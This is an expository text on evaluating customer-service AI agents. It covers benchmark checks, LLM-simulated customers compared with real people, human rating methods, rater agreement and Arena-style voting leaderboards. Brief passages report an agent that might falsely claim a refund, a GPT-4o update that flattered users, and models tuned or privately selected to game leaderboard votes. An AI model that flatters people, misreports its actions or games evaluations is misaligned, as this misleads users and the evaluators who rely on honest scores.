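|---|---|
| Actions | Did the agent successfully call the tools it needed? |
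| Arguments | Did it refund the right order and amount? |
| Order | Did it confirm the customer's identity before the refund? |
| Reply | Did it tell the customer what they needed to know? |
| Final records | Do the records show the refund? |
| Prohibitions | Did it avoid forbidden tools, other customers' details and protected records? |

An LLM judge assesses the replies, and programs do the rest. Each task uses only the checks that apply to it, and the agent has to pass all of them. As in τ-bench, the result is a product:

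*Y* = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₙ

Each *c* is 1 if the agent passes that check and 0 if it doesn't. The agent can't make up for a missing transaction with a good reply, or for a forbidden step with a correct final database.

In one trial, the agent processed a $15.50 checkout twice. The agent passed the checks on its reply, its actions and the order of those actions. The mistake showed up only in the records, where the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155.

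Sixteen systems scored from 64.32% to 83.60%, with Gemini 3.8 Flash first. The top eight were within 2.88 points of each other and ran each task only once, so the order among them doesn't mean much. A company choosing an agent would learn more from the results for its own kind of work. Muse Glimmer 30B, for example, ranked twelfth overall but scored highest on customer support, the hardest area.

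Across all sixteen systems, 650 trials passed the reply check but failed the task. That is about a tenth of the trials with a reply check, and an evaluator who graded only the replies would have counted them all as successes.

The benchmark also shows why avoiding forbidden actions is a poor measure on its own. On the 165 tasks with prohibitions, agents respected every prohibition in 91.2% of trials but passed all the checks in only 66.8%. Reports should always give both rates, because an agent that did nothing would score 100% on the first, for the same reason that it does well on τ-bench's impossible requests.

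The action check brings back the problem of overly strict tests. Wrong or missing tool calls were the largest category of failure for every system, accounting for 54 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 91 failed tasks. Many of these were probably real mistakes, but others may have been valid ways to do the task that its writer didn't think of. Banerjee and colleagues confirmed that a reference solution passes each task, but that doesn't rule out other valid solutions failing. Trials that left the records correct and failed only the action check are worth reading first.

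CRM-Agent-Bench's prohibitions protect only the records that each task names, so an agent could damage an unlisted record and still pass. Banerjee and colleagues note that the benchmarks AppWorld and STATE-Bench protect unrelated records more broadly.

### Identity before refund

Anthropic's advice to grade the result and not the path is a good default, but it fails when the order of steps matters. Order matters when one step authorizes the next, or when the next step is hard to undo. For example, an agent that pays a refund before checking the customer's identity can leave the same records as one that checks first, but if the customer is an impostor, checking afterward doesn't recover the money. Anthropic's own refund example requires an identity check but not that it come before the payment, so an agent that paid first could pass.

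The order of ordinary lookups rarely matters, and often neither does the choice of tool. τ-bench's retail agent can find a customer by email address or by name and zip code, and a grader should accept either.

An order check can require the identity check to come before the refund while allowing any other calls in between. CRM-Agent-Bench supports both this rule and a stricter one that requires an exact sequence, and 164 of its tasks have some requirement about order. The looser rule is almost always better, because an exact sequence also fails an agent that makes a harmless extra lookup.

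*Beyond IVR* (2026) gives more weight to the steps an agent takes, scoring how well it adheres to a company's support policy. Over 703 conversations, agents scored much higher when their scaffold explicitly controlled the policy steps, and GPT-4o-mini could then outperform GPT-4o. That is useful to a company that must follow a set procedure, such as a bank. But a scaffold built around the procedure is bound to score well on following it, and the score doesn't show whether customers got the right result.

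A company can also build the rule into the tool, so that the refund tool won't issue a refund until the system has recorded an identity check. τ-bench does this for some rules. Its tools reject a payment method that isn't on the customer's profile, but leave the agent to work out the baggage allowance. In a real business, building in the rule is the safest option because it protects the customer even when the agent makes a mistake. But it makes evaluation harder, because a careless agent and a careful one may then leave the same records. CRM-Agent-Bench avoids this problem by counting a forbidden call as a failure even when the tool rejects it.

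## Language models playing the user

Before an evaluator can check a customer-service agent's records, the agent has to talk with a customer who reacts to what it says, which a recording of an old conversation can't do. If the recorded customer gave an order number because the original agent asked for it, a new agent that asks for an email address would still get the order number.

Most benchmarks use a language model to play the customer because paying people to do it for every test run is expensive, and people don't behave the same way twice.

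The instructions for such a simulated user usually have four parts. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, reproduce a τ-bench task about a customer called Yusuf Rossi:

- The goal is to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no suitable keyboard is available, Yusuf wants to exchange only the thermostat.
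- The known facts are Yusuf's name, zip code and order number.
- The manner is detail-oriented, and Yusuf wants to settle everything at once.
- The stopping rule tells the model to send a stop signal when the goal is met. Evaluation harnesses usually set a turn limit too, and *LOGIGEN* (2026), a system for generating such tasks, also ends a conversation that has strayed irrecoverably from the instructions.

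At each turn, the model reads the instructions and the conversation so far, then writes the customer's next message.

A simulated user built this way can't change its goal. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares simulated shoppers with real purchase records and finds that the distortion is concentrated among people who did not buy. Such a simulation would be a poor test of a sales agent, but the problem matters less for refunds, where the customer usually does want the money.

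### 451 people take the customer's place

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of simulated users against people on τ-bench, reported in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks. Three people from separate groups attempted each task. They also ran 31 language models as simulated users on the same tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2, so any difference in the results came from the user or from chance.

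The researchers compared users' behavior on four dimensions, each made up of several measures. The table gives one measure for each.

| Dimension | Example measure | People | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Turns with a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Information pattern | Email addresses, order numbers and similar ID-like strings per turn | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
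| Clarification | Turns that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Reaction to errors | Turns that change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

If *M* is the model's value on a measure and *H* is the human value, the similarity score is:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

For GPT-4o's politeness, this gives 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. GPT-4o scores much lower on very short messages, about 7, because people wrote three words or fewer in 29% of their turns and GPT-4o did so in 1%. GPT-4o averages 31.5 out of 100 across all the style measures.

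The *outcome calibration error* measures how much the agent's success rate with simulated users differs from its success rate with people. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five difficulty levels and averaged the size of the gap at each level, weighted by the number of tasks, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out. If the agent did 10 points better with simulated users on the easy half of the tasks and 10 points worse on the hard half, the overall success rates would match but the error would be 0.10.

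After each conversation, the people also filled in a survey about the agent, and the models answered the same questions. The *User-Sim Index* is the average of the four behavior scores, a calibration score and a score for how closely the model's ratings matched people's. The human column shows how well the three groups of people matched one another.

| Component | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
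|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 |
| Outcome calibration | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Survey ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing the user. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

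The index can be a misleading guide to which simulator to use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's writing was very unlike a person's, but it matched people's success rates as well as the groups of people matched one another. An evaluator who only wants to estimate a success rate should look at calibration, and one who wants to study how an agent handles annoyed customers should look at the reaction score. The reaction score is rough, though, because it counts words and phrases across the whole conversation, not just after the agent makes a mistake.

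### An easier customer

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, and its highest success rate was 77.8%.

A task about returning an air purifier shows a likely reason. When the agent asked for a name and zip code, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later wasn't sure which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same user, answered in full sentences, explained that it didn't have the order number, and confirmed the item, order and refund method in one message. The person needed eight turns and GPT-4o three. In another task, the agent opened the wrong reservation. The person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologized and agreed to add three bags to the wrong reservation.

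Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated users create an "easy mode" for agents. But some of the 14-point gap may arise because the participants were acting out someone else's errand from written instructions, and could forget a condition that a real customer would care about. The success rate with real customers could therefore be higher than 63.6%.

Asking the model to act more like a person didn't solve the problem. On 50 of the tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. The share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%, but uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error grew from 0.18 to 0.29.

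### Satisfied customers and failed tasks

Simulated users also generally rated the agent higher than people did. On a three-point question about whether the agent seemed human-like, GPT-5.1's ratings averaged 1.11 points higher, more than half the length of the scale. Its ratings for willingness to use the agent again were 0.83 points higher, where the largest possible difference was four. Its ratings were slightly lower than people's only on whether the agent had completed the task.

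τ-bench's own grade had little to do with what people thought of the conversation. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench failed. They judged 33% of the conversations it passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and the agent overall were almost the same for passes and failures.

The database check isn't necessarily wrong in 70.6% of the cases where it fails an agent, because the participants couldn't see the database and an agent that falsely reported a refund could have satisfied them. Some of the failures may also come from known faults in the tasks. Some of the passes that people disliked may have been correct refusals, since τ-bench passed 81% of the conversations that people marked as blocked by policy. A company that wants to know both whether the agent did the job and how the customer felt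 about it needs both the database records and the survey.

### Whose conversations the simulation misses

Seshadri and colleagues ran GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model playing the user. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could therefore raise the agent's score by about nine points just by replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the user.

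They then had people from four countries attempt 18 of the tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels, with about 40 participants in most groups. They based the difficulty levels on five runs with a simulated user. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34, and the calibration error is in percentage points.

| Participants | Calibration error | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
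| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

Success rates did not differ significantly between countries, but the dialect gap in the United States was clear and grew with age. Among people aged 55 and over, the agent completed 52.1% of tasks for Standard American English speakers and 33.4% for African American Vernacular English speakers, though only 22 people were in the African American Vernacular English group. The Standard American English speakers were all White and the African American Vernacular English speakers were all Black, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between the groups.

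The size of the calibration errors is less certain than the differences between groups. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with the simulated user but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. Part of that gap is probably chance, because an agent with a 20% chance of completing a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. But the same bias affects every group, so it can't easily explain why the errors were larger for some groups than for others.

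Giving the simulated user a local name and city reduced the calibration error by 7.9 points for India, increased it by 8.6 points for Kenya and barely changed it for Nigeria.

Simulated users also make more mistakes in some languages than in others. In *SEATauBench*, Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026) translated whole tasks into Mandarin and four Southeast Asian languages. An LLM judge found critical errors by the simulated user at a rate of 21.0% in English and up to 30.8% in the translated versions. An agent's low score in such a language may therefore be partly due to the simulated user's errors.

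Simulated users can also mislead developers about which problems to fix. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users but only 24.5% of those with people. The user was the main source of failure in 62.2% of the failed conversations with people, for instance through a misunderstanding. A developer who reads only simulated failures would see too few cases where the agent should have noticed that the customer was confused.

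### Obedience and realism

A simulated user can also fail to follow its instructions. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested seven models as users on 375 tasks from newer versions of τ-bench, with GPT-5.5 as the agent. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 turned the user's instructions into four to eight criteria, and another model checked the criteria. Claude then graded the conversations, passing one only if the user met every criterion.

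Changing the simulated user raised the agent's average score from 64.4% to 79.6%. In 24.4% of the trials where the agent succeeded, the simulated user had broken at least one of its instructions. The most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it. One user opened with a name and phone number despite instructions to wait.

When the simulated user gave information too early, the agent's success rate was only about 4 points lower on average. But in successful trials with this fault, the agent made about one fewer tool call, so it got the same credit for less work. Simulated users abandoned or changed the goal much less often, but doing so lowered the success rate by about 51 points.

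The measure of whether the simulated user follows its instructions is also sometimes wrong. In the telecom tasks, the user failed to perform a required action in 54 of 658 trials, but 23 of those conversations still passed every criterion.

Following instructions and behaving realistically are different properties in a simulated user, and an evaluation needs some of both. If the simulated user, Yusuf, forgets his condition about the keyboard and accepts the wrong one, the database won't match the expected result and the agent will fail because of the user's mistake. A test that checks the final state of the database therefore needs a user who follows instructions. But real customers forget things, misread questions and give up, so a user who always follows instructions can't show how the agent copes with that behavior.

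A simulated user can sometimes follow its instructions and behave realistically at once. Waiting to be asked for information, for example, is both what the instructions require and closer to how people behaved in Zhou and colleagues' study. But the two goals can conflict. UserLM-8B was trained to write like a human user, yet it sometimes began a conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. One compromise is to write realistic difficulty into the task, for example by telling the simulated user to give the wrong order number first and correct it when the agent can't find the order. The expected database stays the same, and the agent has to deal with a plausible mistake.

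### Training an agent to suit its simulator

A developer who repeatedly tunes an agent using one simulated user may produce an agent that works well only with that user. For example, if the simulated user always volunteers the order number, the agent may never learn to ask for it.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this with a small assistant model. They trained one copy in conversations with a language model told to role-play a user, and another in conversations with a model trained on messages from real users. LLM judges scored the conversations from 0 to 100.

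| Assistant | Score with the role-playing user | Score with the user trained on real messages | Preferred by people over the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with the role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with the user based on real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

The first training method raised the assistant's score by 20 points with the simulated user it had trained on, but people liked the trained assistant no better than the original. A developer who tested both trained assistants only with the role-playing user would have found them almost identical. The 283 people in the study did writing tasks, so the results may not apply to agents that use tools and change records. Some of the 20-point gain may also come from the assistant learning what the LLM judges liked.

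Training against a less helpful user isn't a complete solution. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) finds that some small agents trained this way on τ²-bench lost fewer points when the user became less forthcoming, but only because they had started from a lower score with a helpful user. In *MIMESIS* (2026), however, replacing GPT-5.5 with a specially trained simulator as the training partner raised agents' average score from 26.1 to 29.5, with gains for every simulated user in the evaluation. Testing an agent with several simulators it hasn't trained on is an easy way to detect overfitting, but those simulators could all share the same unrealistic habits.

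### When to check with people

The reasons for simulating users are mostly practical. In Jain and Sandhu's study, Gemma-31B followed all of its instructions for playing the user in 84.5% of conversations. It cost under two cents per conversation, so simulating the user in all 375 tasks would cost about $7. Seshadri and colleagues expected people to need 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. At that pace, 375 tasks would take people about 60 hours for each version of the agent, which is too long for a developer who changes a prompt every day.

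Simulated users are better for comparing agents than for predicting an exact success rate, since an overly helpful simulated user makes the task easier for every agent. But the comparisons aren't fully reliable either. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ranked nine agents by the reactions of simulated users and compared the rankings with one based on real users. The best simulator's rank correlation was 0.67, which means it put about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order as the real users did.

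One example shows how a simulated user can hide a difference between agents. The user asked for a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered the image files and another only wrote prompts for an image generator, but the simulated user called both results "perfect".

The same team planted ten faults in simulated users, such as approving broken work or favoring one agent, to test which methods of checking simulators would detect them. The behavior measures from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* detected none, and three other existing methods detected five or six. The team's own method detected all ten, but the team had also chosen the faults. A good score on a realism index therefore can't replace a check with people.

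Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks from each domain, both easy and hard. How much human testing is reasonable depends on the claim:

| Claim | Reasonable human check |
|---|---|
| A new version hasn't broken anything | A person reads the conversations that used to pass and now fail |
| One agent is better than another | People try both agents on a sample of tasks, and the evaluator reports whether the order holds |
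| The agent resolves a given share of requests | People attempt a representative set of tasks, and the evaluator reports their success rate as the main result |
| Customers like the agent | People who have used the agent rate it |
| The agent works for all customers | People from each major group take part, with separate results for each |
| Training with a simulator improved the agent | People compare the agent from before and after training |

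For routine comparisons between versions of an agent, the developer should keep the simulated user's model and instructions fixed. Replacing that model can change the score more than most changes to the agent would, so after replacing it, the developer has to rerun the old version of the agent with the new simulated user before comparing the two versions.

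## Human ratings of conversation quality

A customer may get the right refund but only after repeating the order number three times. A single satisfaction score can't show both the good result and the irritating conversation, so evaluators often ask about several qualities separately. They can ask the person who talked with the agent or an outsider who reads the transcript.

Take an invented conversation about a broken kettle, from a shop that accepts returns of damaged goods for 30 days:

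1. The customer reports that the kettle arrived cracked and gives the order number. The agent apologizes warmly and asks for the order number.
2. The customer gives it again. The agent finds the order and offers a refund or a replacement.
3. The customer chooses the replacement and asks how long there is to send back the broken kettle. The agent answers 60 days.
4. The customer says thanks. The agent orders the replacement and gives the delivery date.

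| Dimension | What the rater judges | The kettle conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Do the replies address what the customer is asking about? | Yes |
| Coherence | Do the replies fit together, without contradictions or needless repetition? | The agent asks for a number it already has |
| Factual support | Do the agent's claims agree with the policy and the records? | The deadline is wrong |
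| Helpfulness | Does the customer get what they need? | Yes, a new kettle |
| Empathy | Does the agent respond suitably to the customer's feelings? | Yes, it apologizes |
| Efficiency | Does the conversation avoid wasted turns? | One wasted turn |
| Safety | Do the replies avoid harm, such as dangerous advice or a leak of private details? | Yes |

Who should rate a conversation depends on what is being rated. The customer knows how the apology felt but can't tell that the deadline the agent gave is wrong, and may give the agent full marks before finding out on day 40. An outside rater who has the policy would catch the mistake but could only guess how annoyed the customer was.

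### Two early attempts at one number

In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed a formula for spoken dialogue systems that sets success at the task against the costs of the conversation:

performance = *α* × *N*(success) − [*w*₁ × *N*(cost₁) + *w*₂ × *N*(cost₂) + …]

The costs can include the number of turns or the number of corrections. *N* converts each measure into standard deviations above or below its average, which puts all the measures on the same scale. To set the weights *α* and *w*, the evaluator asks users how satisfied they were, then uses regression to find the weights that best predict their answers.

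Walker and colleagues illustrated this with invented data for two agents that give train times. Agent A scored 0.83 out of 1 for success and agent B scored 0.66, but A's conversations contained 27 utterances spent on corrections, compared with 10 for B. The regression gave success a weight of 0.40 and corrections 0.78. Agent B therefore scored higher overall, 0.44 to −0.44, though the difference wasn't quite statistically significant.

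Satisfaction surveys are a risky source of weights when users discover mistakes only later, as with the kettle deadline. Walker and colleagues also warn against applying one task's weights to another.

Google took a simpler approach with its chatbot Meena. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020), raters judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. If someone says they love tennis, "That's nice" makes sense but isn't specific, because it would fit almost any remark. The score is the average of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific.

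To show why the second question was necessary, the researchers built a bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for the chatbot DialoGPT. But none of the simple bot's replies were specific, so its overall score was 35%. DialoGPT scored 51%, Meena 79% and people 86%. A rater who didn't know the shop's policy would pass the kettle agent's wrong deadline on both questions, because "60 days" is specific and sounds sensible.

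### Four ways to rate the same conversation

Evaluators also have to choose how raters give their verdicts. The scores in this table are invented, for a rater who knows the policy.

| Procedure | What the rater does | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Rating each turn | Gives every reply 1 to 5 | 3, 5, 2 and 5, an average of 3.75 |
| Rating the whole conversation | Gives one score from 1 to 5 at the end | 4 |
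| Choosing between two conversations | Reads this one beside another agent's and picks the better agent | Loses to an agent that is less friendly but gets the deadline right |
| Marking behaviors | Answers yes or no for each listed behavior in each reply | Ignored the customer: 1 of 4 replies. False claim: 1 of 4. Showed empathy: 1 of 4 |

An average of 3.75 could also come from scores of 4, 4, 4 and 3 in a conversation where nothing went seriously wrong. Marking behaviors takes more work, but the results show developers what to fix.

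*ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) introduced the third procedure, which was designed to avoid the problem that one rater's 4 on a scale may be another's 3. Raters choose between speakers by answering a question such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) introduced the fourth, which defined 16 behaviors, including contradicting oneself, ignoring the user and stating false facts. Raters had to pass a training session for each group of behaviors before they could start.

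### Which procedure notices a difference?

Finch and colleagues compared all four procedures. Students held 400 conversations with four chatbots, and paid raters then graded every conversation using each procedure. Four chatbots make six pairs, and the last column shows how many of those pairs had a statistically significant difference, averaging the paper's counts across all the qualities or behaviors each procedure covered.

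| Procedure | Median minutes per conversation | Pairs told apart, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Marking behaviors | 15.2 (for a shortened list) | 3.3 |
| Rating each turn | 19.9 | 3.3 |
| Rating the whole conversation | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Choosing between two conversations | 4.4 | 0.8 |

Some behaviors did much better than the average. Counting false factual claims separated all six pairs, while a single rating of overall quality separated only one. But the comparison used about the same number of conversations for each procedure, and a rater could give overall scores to five conversations in the time it takes to mark the behaviors in one. Rating more conversations would make the overall scores more sensitive. Finch and colleagues recommend rating whole conversations to measure overall quality and marking behaviors to find specific strengths and weaknesses.

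Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, found no procedure that was best for every comparison. They tested three pairs of chatbots and expected the first of each pair to be better, so they treated a higher win rate for it as a sign of sensitivity. These are the results for the question of which chatbot people would prefer to talk to:

| Pair | Choice at each turn | Choice between conversations | Separate marks for each turn | Separate rating at the end |
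|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer vs. shorter replies | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Larger vs. smaller model | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| With vs. without training on dialogue | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

Raters who had just typed a message quickly noticed a reply that made no sense, which probably explains the 93%. The higher percentages in the first row are harder to interpret, because putting two conversations side by side makes a difference in length obvious. They could reflect a bias toward long replies as much as a more sensitive test. In a fifth procedure, where each chatbot talked to itself and people compared the conversations, the model that wrote longer replies won 82% of the time.

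The two studies have conflicting findings about asking raters to choose between conversations, perhaps because Finch's conversations had about 30 turns and Smith's only 12. It is hard to remember one long conversation accurately while reading another. Both studies used chatbots from 2021 or earlier, so their figures don't apply to current agents, but the trade-offs between the procedures probably still do.

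Smith and colleagues also found that marks for later replies predicted the final rating better than marks for earlier ones, which suggests that raters give more weight to the end of a conversation. A developer could exploit this by training an agent to say goodbye warmly, but the kettle customer would still have the wrong deadline.

### When 85% agreement means very little

If two raters agree on 85% of replies, their verdicts look reliable. But suppose each of them approves 90% of replies completely at random. They both approve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree 82% of the time without reading anything. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

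kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For these raters, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.17. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Out of 200 replies, each rater would have rejected 20, but only five replies would have been rejected by both. A developer who wants to find bad replies would learn little from either rater's rejections.

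If the raters had each approved half of the replies, chance agreement would be 50% and the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Kappa therefore depends on how common bad replies are, and it can fall as an agent improves even if the raters are just as careful. When failures are rare, evaluators should also report how many rejections the raters agree on.

*Krippendorff's alpha* uses the same idea and also works for larger groups of raters. In Google's study, raters agreed on whether a reply was sensible 76% of the time, but alpha was only 0.42. They agreed on whether a reply was specific 66% of the time, with an alpha of 0.30. Adiwardana and colleagues considered this reasonable because they averaged hundreds of labels for each chatbot. Averaging cancels out random mistakes, but it doesn't make the rating of a single reply trustworthy or remove a bias the raters share.

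Clearer questions can help raters agree. Finch and colleagues found that raters generally agreed more about specific behaviors than about ratings or choices. Li and colleagues tested different wordings of the same question, and agreement on which of two speakers was more interesting ranged from 69.6% to 86.7%. But each question had only about 20 answers, so that gap amounts to three or four people and could be chance.

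### Error or taste?

Some disagreements between raters have a right answer. If one accepts the 60-day deadline and another rejects it, the evaluator can check the policy. But if one finds the apology kind and another finds it gushing, both may be right about what they would want as customers.

It isn't always obvious which type of disagreement a low kappa reflects. One way to find out is to show raters some of the same replies again a few weeks later. A rater who changes their mind was probably careless or unsure, while one who gives the same verdict either has a real preference or has misunderstood the instructions. Asking the consistent raters for their reasons should show which.

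Evaluators should correct raters' errors but report differences in taste. If 60% of raters like an agent's apology and 40% find it irritating, a majority vote records a pass and hides the 40%. A company that saw the split could test a shorter apology or check whether one group of customers dislikes it more than others.

### One impression behind every score

Raters who like an agent tend to score it well on everything, which psychologists call the *halo effect*. A survey with eight dimensions may therefore provide little more information than a survey with one. Finch and colleagues found that their ratings of whole conversations overlapped heavily in this way. When raters instead marked specific behaviors, most of the behaviors that mattered for quality each added distinct information.

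Smith and colleagues saw a similar pattern when people chose between replies. When two chatbots differed in reply length, the one with longer replies won 63% of choices on preference, 63% on sounding human and 68% on being interesting. When raters scored one chatbot's replies and saw all three questions together, they gave clearly lower scores for being interesting. Smith and colleagues suggest that seeing the questions side by side helps people tell them apart. But seeing them together can't be enough on its own, because Finch's raters also scored all eight dimensions in one sitting.

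Raters miss factual mistakes most easily when a conversation makes a good impression. In Finch's study, how well a chatbot handled facts poorly predicted how highly people rated the conversation. In the τ-bench survey, people believed that most of the failed tasks had succeeded. Evaluators can reduce the problem by giving factual questions to separate raters who have the records, and by asking every rater to point to the reply that justifies a low score.

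### How votes become a ranking

The most widely used human ratings of language models come from public votes. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one, declares a tie or marks both as bad. The site then ranks the models using the *Bradley–Terry* formula, which gives each model a strength *s*:

chance that A beats B = *s*(A) / [*s*(A) + *s*(B)]

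Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes. Strengths of 3 and 2 fit this result, since 3 / (3 + 2) = 60%. The leaderboard shows the gap between two models as 400 × log₁₀ of the ratio of their strengths, which here is 400 × log₁₀(3/2), or about 70 points. If B also beats a third model 60% of the time, the formula predicts that A would beat the third model 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. With many models, a program finds the set of strengths that best fits all the votes.

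The top models' scores are very close. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly report on the rankings, lists Claude Fable 5 first in early September with 1,507 points and Claude Opus 4.6 second with 1,505. Each score has an error margin of four or five points. A two-point lead means winning 50.3% of votes. The leader would win only about 54% of votes against Qwen3.8 Max, which is in 22nd place with 1,480 points.

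A single strength score also hides what each model is good at. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, show that a model's rank depends on which prompts people choose and which other models are on the list. They also simulated coordinated cheating on public data from the site. Individual methods moved some models up by 15 to 20 places, and combined methods by as many as 45. Small distortions can move a model many places because so many models have nearly equal scores. The simulation doesn't show that anyone has cheated this way, or that the cheating would get past a live site's defenses.

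### Stricter voters, same models

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studies how raters change, using 1.26 million of the site's votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models that stayed the same. For a given pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

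The same voters became harsher over time, and new voters were harsher from the start, so a change in who was voting can't fully explain the rise. It also persisted when Chen and colleagues controlled for the language and difficulty of the prompts. Voters probably became harsher because better models had raised their expectations. But in 2024 the stronger model in each pair kept winning about the same share of the votes that had a winner.

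A company that tracks its agent's average satisfaction score could therefore see it fall when nothing about the agent has changed. Comparisons between two agents are more stable. Smith and colleagues found that separate ratings varied with the day they were collected, so they rated all the chatbots at the same time. A company could do the same by mixing in replies from an old, unchanged version of its agent. In Chen's data, adjusting for the trend in votes on other unchanged models reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

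### Longer answers and bold text

In *RSI Arena* (2026), a smaller voting experiment, the longer answer won 72% of 999 votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzes about 137,000 votes from a French government arena and finds that bold text and a varied vocabulary were most consistently linked to winning. Voters may still have been judging substance, because a longer answer may include a step that the shorter one left out.

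*Style control* is meant to separate the two. It adds differences in length, headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley–Terry calculation, which estimates how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting. When LMSYS (2024), which ran the site at the time, introduced style control, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place on hard prompts. In *RSI Arena*, style control cut the gap between the best and worst of ten models from 365 points to 208, which lowered the best model's expected win rate against the worst from 89% to 77%.

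Adjusting scores for length can also penalize a model whose answers are long because they explain things thoroughly. A more direct test of formatting's effect would show voters the same answer with and without the bold text.

Changing the task can also reduce the effect of length. *SocialArena* (2026) has people judge short role-played replies against detailed criteria and give a reason for every choice. The longer reply won only 51% of the time, but the median difference in length was three tokens, so voters had little chance to show a preference for length.

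Voters may also respond to things other than the text. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French arena, mentions that people may favor faster answers or vote without reading both.

### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

A flattering answer can also win votes. Arena introduced a "sentiment control" after noticing that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive. In April 2025 Meta entered a special version of its Llama 4 Maverick model. Arena later said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). Arena then added the version that people could download.

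The same month, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, days after releasing it. The updated model praised users excessively and agreed with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to do something rash. OpenAI later said that several changes to the model's training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together probably weakened the training that limited flattery.

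The update had looked good in automated evaluations and in trials with a small share of users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. Users rate a reply when they read it, but the harm from bad encouragement may come much later. To catch this, an evaluator can have a tester propose a bad plan, then ask raters separately whether the model pointed out the problem and whether they liked the reply.

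### Picking the best of 27 versions

A developer can improve its ranking on Chatbot Arena by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found 27 private Meta models on the site in the months before the Llama 4 release. Every score is partly luck, so the highest of several tends to be too high. To show this, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between.

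The paper also includes a simulation, but reports its results inconsistently. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while another gives about 50 points from testing 20.

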